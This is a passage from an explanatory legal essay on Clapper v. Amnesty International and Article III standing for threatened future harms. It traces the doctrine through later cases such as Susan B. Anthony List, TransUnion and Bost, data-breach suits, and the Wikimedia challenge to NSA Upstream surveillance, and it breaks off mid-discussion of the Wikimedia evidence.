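# Clapper v. Amnesty International and lawsuits over future AI harms

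## What did the Supreme Court decide in Clapper, and why?

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations could not challenge a surveillance law in federal court. The group believed the government would eventually use the law to intercept their phone calls and emails. The majority held that people can sue over a threatened injury only if it is "certainly impending", and that they cannot meet this requirement by spending money to avoid a less certain harm. The Court did not decide whether the surveillance was lawful. Anyone who asks a federal court to prevent a future harm, including harm from AI systems, now has to address this ruling.

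### Standing, and why it comes first

Article III of the Constitution gives federal courts power over "Cases" and "Controversies". The Supreme Court reads those words to require the plaintiff to have a personal stake in the outcome, which lawyers call standing. The plaintiff must establish three elements. Injury in fact is a harm that is concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent. Traceability means that the injury comes from the conduct the plaintiff challenges, and not from the independent choice of someone outside the case. Redressability means that a court order would probably cure or reduce the injury. Clapper reached the Supreme Court at summary judgment, the stage at which a judge decides whether the written evidence leaves anything to try. At that stage, a plaintiff must support each element with evidence, not just allegations.

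A court decides standing before the merits because it has no power to decide the merits if the plaintiff lacks standing. A plaintiff with an excellent constitutional argument can therefore lose without any judge considering it. A judge who ruled on a statute at the request of someone it did not affect would be supervising Congress, which the Constitution does not ask judges to do. The Second Circuit, whose ruling in *Amnesty International USA v. Clapper* (2011) the Supreme Court reversed, added a more practical reason, which is that people with something to lose argue harder and real facts help a court see what its decision will do. The Supreme Court said that it applies the test especially strictly when the merits would require it to decide whether an action by Congress or the President is constitutional, and that it had often found that plaintiffs lacked standing in cases about intelligence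 and foreign affairs.

### The law and the people who challenged it

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges approve wiretaps for intelligence purposes. Under the original Act the government had to identify or describe each target, show probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent, and specify the phone line or other facility it meant to monitor. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, dropped those requirements for foreigners abroad. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence could authorise a whole programme of surveillance for up to a year, once the surveillance court had approved their general procedures for choosing targets and for limiting what agencies kept about Americans. The government could not target Americans, or anyone in the United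 States. It could still pick up an American's half of a conversation with a foreigner it had targeted. (The authority lapsed in June 2026, perhaps only for a time, as Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) reported.)

Four lawyers and nine organisations, including Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and The Nation magazine, sued on 10 July 2008, the day Section 702 became law. They asked the court to declare the section unconstitutional and to issue a permanent injunction against its use. Both are forms of prospective relief, meaning court orders about future conduct rather than damages for past conduct.

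The plaintiffs' evidence described the people they talked to in their work. Scott McKay, a lawyer, had represented Sami Al-Hussayen, a Saudi whom a jury acquitted of terrorism charges in 2004, and was helping to represent Khalid Sheik Mohammed at Guantánamo Bay. He spoke regularly with relatives, experts and investigators abroad. Sylvia Royce represented another Guantánamo prisoner and took calls from the man's brother in Germany. Joanne Mariner of Human Rights Watch tracked down people whom the CIA had sent to countries where they were tortured, partly by phoning former detainees and activists in Jordan, Egypt, Pakistan, Afghanistan and Gaza. A professor of legal ethics said that lawyers in McKay's position had a duty to keep client confidences off the phone if interception was reasonably likely.

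The plaintiffs drew two theories of injury from these facts. The first was that the government would probably intercept their communications at some point. The second was that the risk of interception was already harming them, because it led them to avoid some calls and emails, speak in generalities, and travel to talk in person.

The district judge rejected both theories, but the Second Circuit accepted both. On the second theory, the judges reasoned that spending money is a very ordinary injury, and the government had not disputed that the plaintiffs had spent it. The odds of interception therefore mattered only to traceability, meaning whether the law had caused the spending, and a fear of interception was enough to show that unless it was "fanciful, paranoid, or otherwise unreasonable". On the first theory, the court required an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception and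 found one. It reasoned that Congress had passed the law so that agencies would use it, and that the plaintiffs talked to exactly the people those agencies would want to hear. The surveillance court was unlikely to block the agencies, having approved 2,081 of the 2,082 applications it received in 2008, though the judges did not know how many of those came after the new law. When the government asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, its judges split six to six, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Petitioners*, and the ruling stood until the Supreme Court took it up.

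### Five things that had to happen

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, rejected the "objectively reasonable likelihood" test on the ground that earlier cases, chiefly *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990), require a threatened injury to be certainly impending, not merely possible. Most of his argument concerned the feared injury itself, which he broke into five events, all of which had to occur before any plaintiff suffered it.

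First, the government would have to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts, since it could not target the plaintiffs themselves. The plaintiffs did not know how it chose its targets. Alito quoted the journalist Christopher Hedges, who had declared that he had "no choice but to assume" that the government might be listening, and treated the word "assume" as an admission that he did not know. Alito added that Section 702 allowed surveillance but did not require it, so any surveillance depended on how officials used their discretion.

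Second, the government would have to use Section 702 to do it, and it had other means. It could use the older parts of the 1978 Act if it could show probable cause, or it could get information from foreign intelligence services. By its own account, it could also use programmes abroad under a presidential order, Executive Order 12333, without approval from the surveillance court. The plaintiffs had not challenged any of these.

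The third link was the surveillance court's approval. The majority relied on a general reluctance to let standing depend on guesses about what independent decision-makers, including judges, will do. Alito addressed the last two links in a sentence each. The government might try to collect the contacts' communications and fail, and if it succeeded, it might collect conversations in which no plaintiff took part.

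All five links count against imminence, because a harm that depends on five uncertain events is hard to call certainly impending. The second link alone also defeats traceability. Even if McKay could have proved that the government would record his next call to Saudi Arabia, he would still have lost on the majority's reasoning, because he could not say which legal power the government would use, and an interception under some other power would not be an injury from Section 702. Redressability played no part in the holding, although the government had argued that an injunction against one method of surveillance would leave the others in place.

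The majority put no numbers on the links in its chain, but simple arithmetic supports its reasoning up to a point. Five independent events that are each 90 per cent likely will all occur only about 59 per cent of the time, so a chain of plausible steps can lead to a doubtful result. But the plaintiffs needed the government to intercept only one call, from any of them, over years of work. If each message ran a separate risk of one in a thousand, 5,000 messages would make at least one interception more than 99 per cent likely. The risks to real messages are not separate, because a single decision to target a contact exposes everything that contact says. Even so, the number of conversations matters a great deal to the fourth and fifth links, and Alito does not account for it in his two sentences.

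### Why the plane tickets did not count

The majority also rejected the second theory, which was meant to avoid the chain altogether, as a repackaged version of the first. Alito wrote that plaintiffs "cannot manufacture standing" by harming themselves out of fear of something that is not certainly impending. Borrowing from Judge Reena Raggi, who had dissented in the Second Circuit, he objected that under that court's approach, a plaintiff who could not show that interception was imminent could lower the standard of proof by buying a plane ticket. The plaintiff would then need to show only that the fear behind the purchase was not irrational.

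The majority also objected on factual grounds. McKay's strongest evidence was that the government had intercepted some 10,000 phone calls and 20,000 emails involving Al-Hussayen. But it had intercepted them before 2008, under older authority, so McKay had much the same reason for caution before Section 702 existed. The majority also noted that the plaintiffs had raised foreign travel but cited only one specific trip, a lawyer's journey to New York to meet other lawyers.

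The Court cited as precedent *Laird v. Tatum*, a 1972 case about an Army programme that gathered information on public activities with the potential to cause civil disorder. The Second Circuit had noted that roughly sixty agents took part and that most of the material came from the press or public meetings. The plaintiffs said the programme's mere existence chilled their speech. The Supreme Court held in *Laird* that a subjective chill was no substitute for a specific present harm or a specific threat of future harm.

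The Second Circuit had thought Laird had little in common with this case. The Laird plaintiffs had cast doubt on whether the programme had chilled them at all and had identified no concrete cost, whereas McKay and the others had changed how they worked and spent money doing so. The Clapper majority gave this difference no weight. It held that because interception was not certainly impending, the costs were simply a product of fear, which Laird had already ruled out as a basis for standing. This extends Laird considerably, from people who felt inhibited to people who had acted on that feeling at their own expense.

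The rule has limits, as Alito showed when he distinguished earlier cases in which plaintiffs had standing. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), residents who stopped using a river had standing because nobody denied that a company was polluting it. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), growers of conventional alfalfa had standing to challenge the deregulation of a genetically engineered variety. They could show where farmers were planting the engineered crop, and that the bees that pollinate alfalfa fly at least two to ten miles. So precautions can support standing when the danger behind them is well enough established. The alfalfa growers could collect evidence of that danger, but McKay could not, because the government's list of targets was secret. In a footnote, the majority also conceded that some earlier cases had accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, a looser phrase,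 but it left open how that phrase relates to "certainly impending."

### Breyer's dissent

In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg, Sotomayor and Kagan, wrote that the only question was whether the plaintiffs' injury was actual or imminent. Nobody denied that government interception of a private call is a concrete injury, and an injunction would prevent it. Breyer proposed to answer the question as people answer everyday questions about the future, by looking at what the parties do, what they want and what they have done before.

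The plaintiffs held conversations of the kind Section 702 was written to reach, about terrorism and detainees, with foreigners who were not themselves agents of a foreign power. They had strong reasons to continue, and the government had strong reasons to listen, since its job is to learn what it can about suspected terrorists and the people around them. It had already intercepted the 30,000 calls and emails. As evidence that it had the means to intercept more, Breyer cited a newspaper report that the National Security Agency was intercepting and storing 1.7 billion communications a day. The surveillance court was not much of an obstacle. Of 1,676 applications in 2011, the government withdrew two and the court approved the rest, 30 of them with changes. The court had called its own review under Section 702 "narrowly circumscribed".

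Breyer wrote that nothing weighed against this. The government did not deny its motive or its capacity, and it described no system for avoiding calls that happened to include an American lawyer or journalist. He argued that anyone who disputes a strong prediction by pointing to a special circumstance, such as a chemical that keeps streets dry in pouring rain, should have to show that the circumstance exists. He concluded that if the government was doing its job, it would probably intercept at least one of these conversations.

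The dissent also contains an answer to the second link, though Breyer did not present it as one. Some of the plaintiffs' contacts, such as detainees' relatives and expert witnesses, were neither foreign powers nor agents of one, so the older parts of the Act did not reach them. If the government wanted those conversations with a court's approval, Section 702 was the natural way to get them, and it was easier to use. The government could still have relied on Executive Order 12333 or foreign intelligence services, but this suggests that at least some interceptions would come under the challenged law, and one would be enough. The 30,000 past interceptions are less helpful here because they are equally good evidence that the government was interested in McKay's client and that it could pursue that interest without Section 702.

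Breyer argued that the Court had never used "certainly impending" to require certainty that an injury would happen. In a 1923 case it had said that a certainly impending injury "is enough", which made certainty sufficient but not necessary. In other cases the phrase concerned when an injury would happen, not whether it would. Whitmore involved a remote possibility. A prisoner objected that another man's unappealed death sentence would be missing from a state database used to compare sentences. For the omission to harm him, he would have had to win federal relief from his own sentence, receive a second death sentence, and then lose an appeal because of the missing data. But the Court had let landlords challenge a rent ordinance before they had tried to raise any rent it would forbid, and had let nursing home residents challenge a transfer rule when the home had not threatened to move them.

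Breyer, dissenting, asked how the majority would treat ordinary cases. If unlawful dam-building created a high risk that nearby houses would flood, would a court refuse to hear the owners' case because the risk was 60 per cent and not 90? He also gave the example of a merchant who has promised wheat to an American buyer but threatens to ship it to India. The merchant may change his mind, or the ship may turn round, yet courts hear buyers' claims in such cases. Breyer would have required a "reasonable probability" or "high probability" of harm, and he thought these plaintiffs easily met that standard.

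Breyer's prediction is more plausible, because the plaintiffs' affidavits make it hard to believe that the government would never intercept any of their calls. The majority's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. It required specific facts about targeting, which only the government had. At oral argument, someone suggested that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was intercepting the plaintiffs' communications. Alito called the suggestion "puzzling" because the plaintiffs had the burden of proving standing. He added that a terrorist could learn whether he was under surveillance by filing a suit and seeing whether the court dismissed it. That is a real problem, but requiring plaintiffs to prove targeting also means that the more complete the secrecy, the weaker their case for standing, whatever the true odds of interception.

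### Could anyone else bring the challenge?

The plaintiffs warned that a ruling against them would leave no way to challenge Section 702 in court. The majority replied that even if nobody else could sue, that was no reason to let these plaintiffs do so. It also said that other routes to court review existed. The surveillance court reviewed the government's procedures, and a phone or internet company could contest an order to assist. Most importantly, if the government meant to use information "obtained or derived from" Section 702 surveillance against someone in court, it had to tell that person, who could then challenge the surveillance. Alito added that if the government prosecuted a lawyer's foreign client with such evidence, the lawyer would also have a stronger basis for standing.

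The point about notice closely followed an assurance in the Department of Justice's brief, which Solicitor General Donald Verrilli repeated to the justices when he argued the case for the government. But the government was not giving defendants this notice. The Intercept (2014) reported that no criminal defendant had received one between the passage of Section 702 in 2008 and late 2013. Prosecutors had been reading the words "derived from" so narrowly that nobody qualified, according to Just Security's *Why Aren't Criminal Defendants Getting Notice of Section 702 Surveillance*, which drew on the journalist Charlie Savage's book *Power Wars*. Verrilli apparently had not known. In Savage's account, he asked a meeting of senior government lawyers whether anyone thought the practice was lawful, and no one raised a hand.

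The Department changed its policy in 2013 and reviewed old prosecutions. One defendant it then notified was Agron Hasbajrami, who had pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. He was already serving a 180-month sentence when the government revealed that some of its evidence had come from earlier Section 702 surveillance (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

In a letter to Senator Mark Udall on 24 December 2013, the Department of Justice (2013) maintained that its brief had been "an accurate statement of the law". The brief was accurate because the statute does require what the brief said the government must do. But the majority used the statement to show that people would in fact be able to challenge the surveillance, and for that purpose what the government did in practice mattered more than what the statute required.

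The same letter dealt with a second omission, which concerns the first link of the chain. While the case was pending, the government was secretly using Section 702 to collect messages "about" a target, for example because they contained the target's email address, even if the target had neither sent nor received them. The Court had assumed that the plaintiffs' theory required the government to target their contacts. The Department answered that the programme was classified and made no difference to the case, since the plaintiffs would have been guessing about that kind of collection too. Wyden and Udall (2014) replied that the courts should judge whether it mattered, but accepted that the Court might well have ruled the same way.

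The Court probably would have ruled the same way had it known how narrowly the Justice Department read "derived from." The majority's legal reply, that a lack of other challengers is no reason to find standing, did not depend on anyone receiving notice, and the narrow reading gave the plaintiffs no evidence that the government was listening to them. The majority's factual reply, that defendants would receive notice and could challenge the surveillance, is weaker. Notice goes only to people against whom the government uses the evidence, so it was always going to reach few people. A journalist whose calls are stored in a database but never used in court receives none. Few defendants have received notice either. A later count in Just Security found six belated notices between October 2013 and April 2014 and five more by 2018, although a federal oversight board had reported in 2014 that Section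 702 had contributed to well over 100 terrorism arrests. A search of public court dockets for the same article found no notices in the five years after 2018. The Department had issued 32 pages of internal guidance on the meaning of "derived from" in 2016, but it refused to release them.

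## How likely must a future harm be before a federal court will hear the case?

The Supreme Court has never defined "certainly impending" or "substantial risk" as a percentage. Since Clapper, it has mostly asked for a substantial risk, and plaintiffs have tended to show one when they could point to something that had already happened, such as a past prosecution or a measured gap in census responses.

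### Footnote 5

The looser phrase, "substantial risk", comes from footnote 5 of Alito's majority opinion in *Clapper*. He conceded there that the Supreme Court does not always require plaintiffs to show that a harm is literally certain. In some cases, he wrote, it had found standing because of a substantial risk of harm, which may prompt people to reasonably spend money to avoid it. He cited the cases of the alfalfa growers, the landlords and the nursing home residents, as well as *Babbitt v. Farm Workers* (1979), a challenge to a law that penalised deceptive publicity in consumer boycotts.

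Alito then withdrew most of this concession. He wrote that "to the extent" the substantial risk standard was relevant and distinct from the "clearly impending" requirement, the plaintiffs failed it too, because their theory needed too many inferences. He added that plaintiffs must prove concrete facts showing that the defendant's actual conduct caused the risk, and cannot rely on guesses about what independent people will choose to do. "Clearly" looks like a slip, since the phrase elsewhere in the opinion is "certainly impending". If so, it is mild evidence that he did not think the words marked an exact threshold.

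The footnote can be read as recognising two standards. Marty Lederman, a law professor, read it this way in SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List, Clapper footnote 5* (2014), describing it as an apparent alternative holding that the plaintiffs, who lost under the strict test, would also have lost under the loose one. On this reading, lower courts have two tests and no instructions for choosing between them.

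Breyer's dissent supports a different reading, that the Court has one standard but words it in several ways. He collected phrases from earlier cases, including "realistic danger", "genuine threat of enforcement" and "sufficient likelihood", and concluded that "certainly" merely emphasises "impending".

A third possibility is that Clapper set a stricter rule for national security. Alito did call for extra strictness in constitutional challenges to acts of Congress or the President, and the four cases in the footnote are consistent with this, because none of them was such a challenge. But the Court has accepted less than certainty in other cases that were. In *Davis v. Federal Election Commission* (2008), a candidate could challenge a federal law that raised his opponent's fundraising limits, even though the opponent had decided not to use them. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010),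 a case squarely about national security, people who wanted to support designated terrorist organisations could challenge the federal law against doing so. The government had charged 150 people under that law and would not promise not to prosecute the plaintiffs. Unlike McKay, those plaintiffs could point to past enforcement, because prosecutions are public.

### The later cases

The Supreme Court returned to *Clapper*'s footnote a year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). An anti-abortion group wanted to tell voters that members of Congress who had voted for the Affordable Care Act had supported "taxpayer-funded abortion". Ohio made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly spread false statements about candidates. In 2010 one of those members, Steve Driehaus, complained to the state elections commission, and a panel found probable cause that the group had broken the law. Driehaus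 then lost his seat and dropped the complaint. The appeals court thought the threat of a new complaint was speculative, partly because he had left for Africa with the Peace Corps.

The justices unanimously disagreed. Justice Clarence Thomas, citing footnote 5, wrote that a future injury "may suffice" if either it is certainly impending or there is a substantial risk of it. The group had good evidence of risk. The commission had acted against it before and handled 20 to 80 such complaints a year, and anyone, including a political opponent, could file one. A billboard owner had already refused to carry the group's message after receiving a threatening letter. Thomas contrasted this with Clapper, where the plaintiffs had no evidence that anyone had monitored them.

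Lederman pointed out that Thomas's "or" makes the stricter phrase redundant, because any harm that is certainly impending is also a substantial risk. He also thought an actual prosecution of the group was almost unthinkable and so could not have passed the stricter test. But he noted that Thomas had hedged by writing "may suffice", relying on the commission proceedings and the threat of prosecution together, and confining the holding to "the circumstances of this case".

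*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) tested the footnote's warning about independent people. A group of states challenged a citizenship question on the census. They would lose money only if other people, mainly noncitizens, broke the law by not returning the form. The Court still found standing. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the states were relying on the predictable effect of government action on third parties, not on speculation about them. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting in *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), summarised the evidence that noncitizen households had historically responded at lower rates and that an undercount of as little as 2 per cent would cost some states federal funds. Since the census decision, another person's free choice defeats standing only when the plaintiff cannot show what that person will probably choose. The surveillance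 court's record of approving nearly everything is evidence of the same kind, so Alito's objection to the third link in his chain looks weaker now than it did in 2013, although the Court has not withdrawn its particular reluctance to predict what judges will do.

The next change concerned remedies and came in the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit agency had compared only customers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had flagged thousands of innocent people as potential matches. Sergio Ramirez, who learned of his flag when a dealer refused to sell him a car, sued for damages on behalf of 8,185 people. During the seven months at issue, the agency had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to outside businesses, and the Court held that those people had suffered an injury much like defamation. The other 6,332 had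 flags in their internal files and argued that the agency might release that information at any moment.

The 6,332 class members lost, five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a person exposed to a risk may seek an injunction if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial", citing footnote 5. (Thomas had written "or" where Kavanaugh wrote "and", but Kavanaugh did not suggest that he was changing the test.) For damages, he was persuaded by the argument that risk alone is not enough. If a reckless driver swerves behind a woman but she gets home safely, she has no injury to sue over. The plaintiff needs either the harm itself or a separate injury caused by the risk, such as emotional injury. There was no evidence that the class members had suffered such an injury, or even that they knew about the flags.

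Kavanaugh also found the risk too speculative in any case. He compared an unreleased file to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer, but the evidence of risk was stronger than that comparison suggests. All the class members had asked for copies of their reports, and the plaintiffs argued that people usually do this before a purchase that requires a credit check. Kavanaugh called this "a serious argument" but thought the inference too weak, since the lawyers could have asked the class members.

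Kavanaugh also wrote the unanimous opinion in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which doctors opposed to abortion challenged federal decisions that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. The doctors neither prescribed nor used the drug. They feared having to treat other doctors' patients in an emergency, but federal law already protected them from performing abortions against their conscience. Kavanaugh described an imminent injury as one "likely to occur soon", and required plaintiffs seeking an injunction to show a "sufficient likelihood" of injury. He cited Clapper for both phrases, though Clapper's own wording is stricter. He was less lenient about spending, and wrote that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" by paying for research and advocacy against a policy.

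In *Bost*, decided in January 2026, the justices argued directly about the footnote. Illinois counts postal ballots that arrive up to two weeks after election day if voters sent them in time. Congressman Michael Bost said that federal law forbids this and that he would have to pay for poll watchers for the extra two weeks. The appeals court said that he had won his previous election with 75 per cent of the vote and was spending money to avoid a hypothetical defeat.

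Roberts, writing for five justices, let Bost sue without showing any risk, reasoning that a candidate has a personal stake in how officials count the votes, win or lose. Requiring a substantial risk of defeat, he wrote, would turn judges into "political prognosticators". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Kagan, would have let Bost sue because of his use of poll watchers, which she compared to the alfalfa growers' precautions. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, thought the substantial risk standard was "not especially exacting" and could be met with polls and past results. In her view, though, Bost had not even alleged that late ballots would favour his opponent.

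All three opinions used substantial risk as the test for whether precautions count toward standing, and Alito, who wrote footnote 5, joined the majority. Barrett also defined an imminent injury as one that is "certainly impending", then a page later applied the looser "substantial risk" as if it meant the same thing. This is good evidence that the two phrases describe one standard. Results are still not predictable, though, since Barrett and Jackson applied the same words to the same poll watchers and reached opposite conclusions.

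### Stolen data

The appeals courts have had the same difficulty with cases in which thieves have taken personal data but not yet used it. In *Lewert v. P.F. Chang's China Bistro* (2016), hackers stole card data from a restaurant chain. John Lewert had found no fraudulent charges on his account, but had spent time checking for them. The Seventh Circuit let him sue, because people who steal card numbers presumably mean to use them. In *Tsao v. Captiva MVP Restaurant Partners* (2021), the Eleventh Circuit ruled that a customer of another hacked chain, who had also found no fraudulent charges, could not sue. It reasoned that card numbers alone rarely let a thief open new accounts. The customer had also cancelled his cards, which removed most of the remaining risk and so arguably weakened his claim. The court held that he could not create standing through the inconvenience of cancelling them.

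The cases differed because another P.F. Chang's customer had found fraudulent charges. Evidence of misuse explains many of the other results too. In *Beck v. McDonald* (2017), the Fourth Circuit rejected a suit by patients of a veterans' hospital after a laptop containing their records disappeared. The patients alleged that 33 per cent of those affected would suffer identity theft. The court answered that more than 66 per cent would suffer no harm, and that this fell far short of a substantial risk. A year later, in *Hutton v. National Board of Examiners in Optometry*, the same court allowed a suit by optometrists whose names someone had already used to apply for credit cards.

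The Second Circuit argued in *McMorris v. Carlos Lopez & Associates* (2021) that the appeals courts were less divided than they seemed. It said that none had ruled out standing based on a risk of identity theft, and that the results mostly depended on whether thieves had targeted the data, whether anyone had misused some of it, and how sensitive it was. That describes many cases fairly, but it doesn't explain why one court infers misuse from the theft itself while another requires evidence of it.

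*TransUnion* then added a second requirement for victims who seek damages, as most do. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), where hackers had posted a former employee's details on the dark web, the Third Circuit held that victims can meet this requirement if a substantial risk has also caused a present harm, such as distress or spending on protection. *Bost* did not resolve the disagreement between the circuits. The majority said that precautions count when they respond to a substantial risk, and both the Seventh and the Eleventh Circuits could accept that without changing their views of how useful a stolen card number is to a thief. In 2026, a victim's chances therefore still depended partly on where they sued.

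### The arithmetic of a chain

The Court did not use this illustration, but suppose that each of the five links in a chain like Alito's has an 80 per cent chance of holding, and that the links are independent, so that one holding makes the others no more likely. The chance that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent, which happens to match the veterans' figure. If each link has a 90 per cent chance, the result is the 59 per cent mentioned earlier, almost exactly the flood risk in Breyer's example.

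| Assumption | Links of 80% | Links of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent links | 33% | 59% |
| Three of the links always hold or fail together | 51% | 73% |
| All five always hold or fail together | 80% | 90% |
| Five independent links, but three separate contacts, any one of whom is enough | 70% | 93% |

Independence between the links is a poor assumption for surveillance. If officials decide that a detainee's brother matters, they become more likely to target him, to seek whatever approval they need and to keep trying until they succeed. Multiplying the links' probabilities as if they were independent then understates the chance of harm. One link can also make another less likely. If the government already monitors the brother through a foreign intelligence service, it has less reason to use Section 702. In the extreme case, exactly one of the five links fails each time, and each fails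 equally often. Every link then holds 80 per cent of the time, but the harm never happens.

How the harm is described matters as much, as the last row of the table shows for a lawyer with three contacts. If the harm is interception under any legal authority, the second link disappears and the probability rises from 33 to 41 per cent, but the lawyer can no longer trace the harm to Section 702. If the harm is the cost of travelling to avoid using the phone, it is certain, which is why the plaintiffs tried that theory.

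Courts limit how broadly a plaintiff may describe the harm. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Court would not let environmental groups rely on the statistical likelihood that some unidentified member, among hundreds of thousands, would be affected. A plaintiff may add up the risks to one person, but an organisation must identify that person.

### Is there a number to find?

In *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, Bradley and Young (2024) argue that courts should stop looking for a minimum probability of harm, because Article III does not contain one, judges are bad at estimating probabilities, and the probability depends on how the harm is described. After a data breach, for example, identity theft may be unlikely, but if wrongful exposure to that risk is itself the injury, the injury has already happened. They think courts should instead ask who should decide whether a given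 risk is enough. Usually, they argue, that is whoever made the law under which the plaintiff is suing, within modest constitutional limits. On this view, if Congress passes a statute to protect people from a certain risk, a judge should not dismiss a suit under it because the risk seems small.

*Standing and Probabilistic Injury* separates two questions that courts treat as one: whether the challenged policy applies to the plaintiff at all, and whether it will harm someone to whom it does apply. Clapper was about the first question, and the paper would confine the decision to cases in which a court cannot readily find out whether the policy applies to the plaintiff. Bost knew that Illinois would apply its rule to his election and was unsure only of the effect. Jackson thought this made no difference, because Bost's feared harm was just as speculative as McKay's. The paper also proposes largely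 abolishing imminence as a separate part of standing and leaving questions of timing to ripeness, the doctrine that lets courts put off disputes not yet ready for decision.

The best reply comes from TransUnion, where Kavanaugh wrote that Congress cannot create an injury simply by giving people a right to sue. Otherwise, courts would supervise private companies and the executive on behalf of people who had not been harmed. If Congress decides which risks count as injuries, the Constitution does little to limit who can sue. Bradley and Young answer that their framework is consistent with TransUnion, which they say courts have read too broadly. But even under a narrow reading, judges still decide whether a risk that Congress has called an injury is real enough to allow a lawsuit.

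A standard can be useful without a numerical threshold, as "beyond reasonable doubt" is for juries. Jackson made a similar point in *Bost* when she wrote that federal courts have assessed substantial risks for decades, in disputes over the census, social media and genetically modified crops. Andrew Sand's student note about Clapper, *Standing Uncertainty*, proposes keeping the substantial risk standard but making it more precise by using expected value, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1 per cent chance of losing $100,000 would then count as much as a 50 per cent chance of losing $2,000. This would help people who face an unlikely disaster, whom a test of probability alone shuts out. But judges already struggle to estimate the probability of a harm, and they would have to estimate its size as well.

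Bradley and Young are right that Article III sets no minimum probability of harm, and the data-breach cases support their point about how courts describe harm. Their alternative works best when a statute specifies the harm it protects people from. It helps much less in a case like Clapper, where the plaintiffs claim that Congress itself violated the Constitution. A judge must then decide how much risk of an unconstitutional search is too much, because no legislature has done so.

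## Can people challenge surveillance they cannot prove, including surveillance by AI?

People can sue over surveillance they cannot yet prove, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at the outset takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. Later they need evidence, and if the programme is secret, the government may be able to keep that evidence out of court. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, survived a motion to dismiss in its suit against the National Security Agency but lost at the evidence stage. Since 2025, plaintiffs have done better in suits over surveillance that officials announce and over agencies' sharing of personal records.

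### From guessing at targets to following the cables

In June 2013, less than four months after *Clapper*, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The government then declassified some material, including a 2011 opinion of the surveillance court. These disclosures revealed much about Upstream, the Section 702 programme that collects communications from the internet's backbone.

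In the Fourth Circuit's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency/Central Security Service* (2021), Judge Albert Diaz describes how the NSA's surveillance works. The NSA chooses a target and identifies "selectors" for that person, such as an email address or phone number, but not keywords or names. It sends the selectors to telecommunications companies, which must help it find matching messages on their networks. Those networks include a fairly small number of cables that carry traffic into and out of the United States. Each message crosses these cables as separate packets of data, mixed with everyone else's. Software filters out purely domestic traffic, scans the rest for selectors and stores what matches.

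The order of these steps matters to a plaintiff. Scott McKay, the lawyer in *Clapper*, had to guess whether the government had targeted the people he phoned. But software that searches a cable for a target's messages may have to copy other people's messages first. Anyone whose messages are copied has a complaint, even if the government has no interest in anyone they know.

Nine organisations sued over the NSA's Upstream surveillance in 2015, including Wikimedia and three of the *Clapper* plaintiffs (Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and The Nation). They estimated that they took part in more than a trillion international communications a year, nearly all of them Wikimedia's. One of their arguments was that, with so many messages, the NSA was virtually certain to copy at least one, even if its chance of copying any particular message was only one in ten billion.

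The arithmetic is right. A trillion messages at those odds would produce about 100 interceptions a year on average, and if the risks were independent, the chance of none would be negligible. The district judge correctly objected that the plaintiffs had no factual basis for the one in ten billion figure, but even if the real chance were 20 times smaller, at least one interception would still be more than 99 per cent likely. The assumption of independence is a more serious problem, because if the NSA monitored only cables that a plaintiff's messages never used, it would intercept none of those messages, however many there were.

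The argument that succeeded on appeal in 2017 relied very little on probabilities. Wikimedia alleged that its traffic, which goes to readers all over the world, used every international cable, and that the NSA monitored at least one of them. It also alleged that the NSA had to copy all the international text-based traffic on that cable to find its targets' messages reliably. If these allegations are true, the NSA has copied some of Wikimedia's messages. The Fourth Circuit held that Wikimedia had plausibly alleged an actual injury directly caused by Upstream, so it let Wikimedia's case continue.

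The other eight plaintiffs lost because they could not say that their messages used every cable. They had to allege instead that the NSA was copying substantially all text-based communications entering or leaving the country, which they inferred from its incentives to collect broadly. The court would not accept a claim about what the NSA "must" be doing based only on the agency's goals. So Wikimedia could sue because of the amount and reach of its traffic, while Human Rights Watch could not, although it plausibly had more to fear from someone reading its messages.

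### One sentence from a secret court

Back in the district court, Wikimedia had to support its allegations with evidence. The government did not dispute that Wikimedia's traffic used every international cable. For the other two parts of the claim, Wikimedia relied mainly on one sentence in the declassified 2011 opinion, where the surveillance court wrote that the government "readily concedes" that the NSA "will acquire" certain domestic messages if they travel over "an international Internet link being monitored by NSA".

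The government replied that the meaning of "international Internet link" was classified. Diaz wrote that the phrase might be code for something else, but that it was sensible to assume it meant a cable between countries. He also thought "will acquire" implied that the NSA copied everything on a monitored cable, because otherwise it could not be sure of getting any particular message.

Judge Allison Rushing disagreed with the second inference. She pointed out that the surveillance court had been asking whether the NSA collected domestic messages on purpose or by accident, and that a concession that it did so on purpose does not show that it collected all of them. The government's technical expert, Henning Schulzrinne, had suggested that the NSA could in theory program a router to ignore some internet addresses before copying anything, and so miss Wikimedia's traffic. Wikimedia's expert, Scott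 Bradner, admitted that this was possible but thought it unlikely, because the filtering could overload the router and the NSA would have to put its own equipment in the middle of a company's network or tell the company's staff what it was filtering for. An optical splitter, which diverts part of the light in a fibre-optic cable to make an exact copy, avoids those problems.

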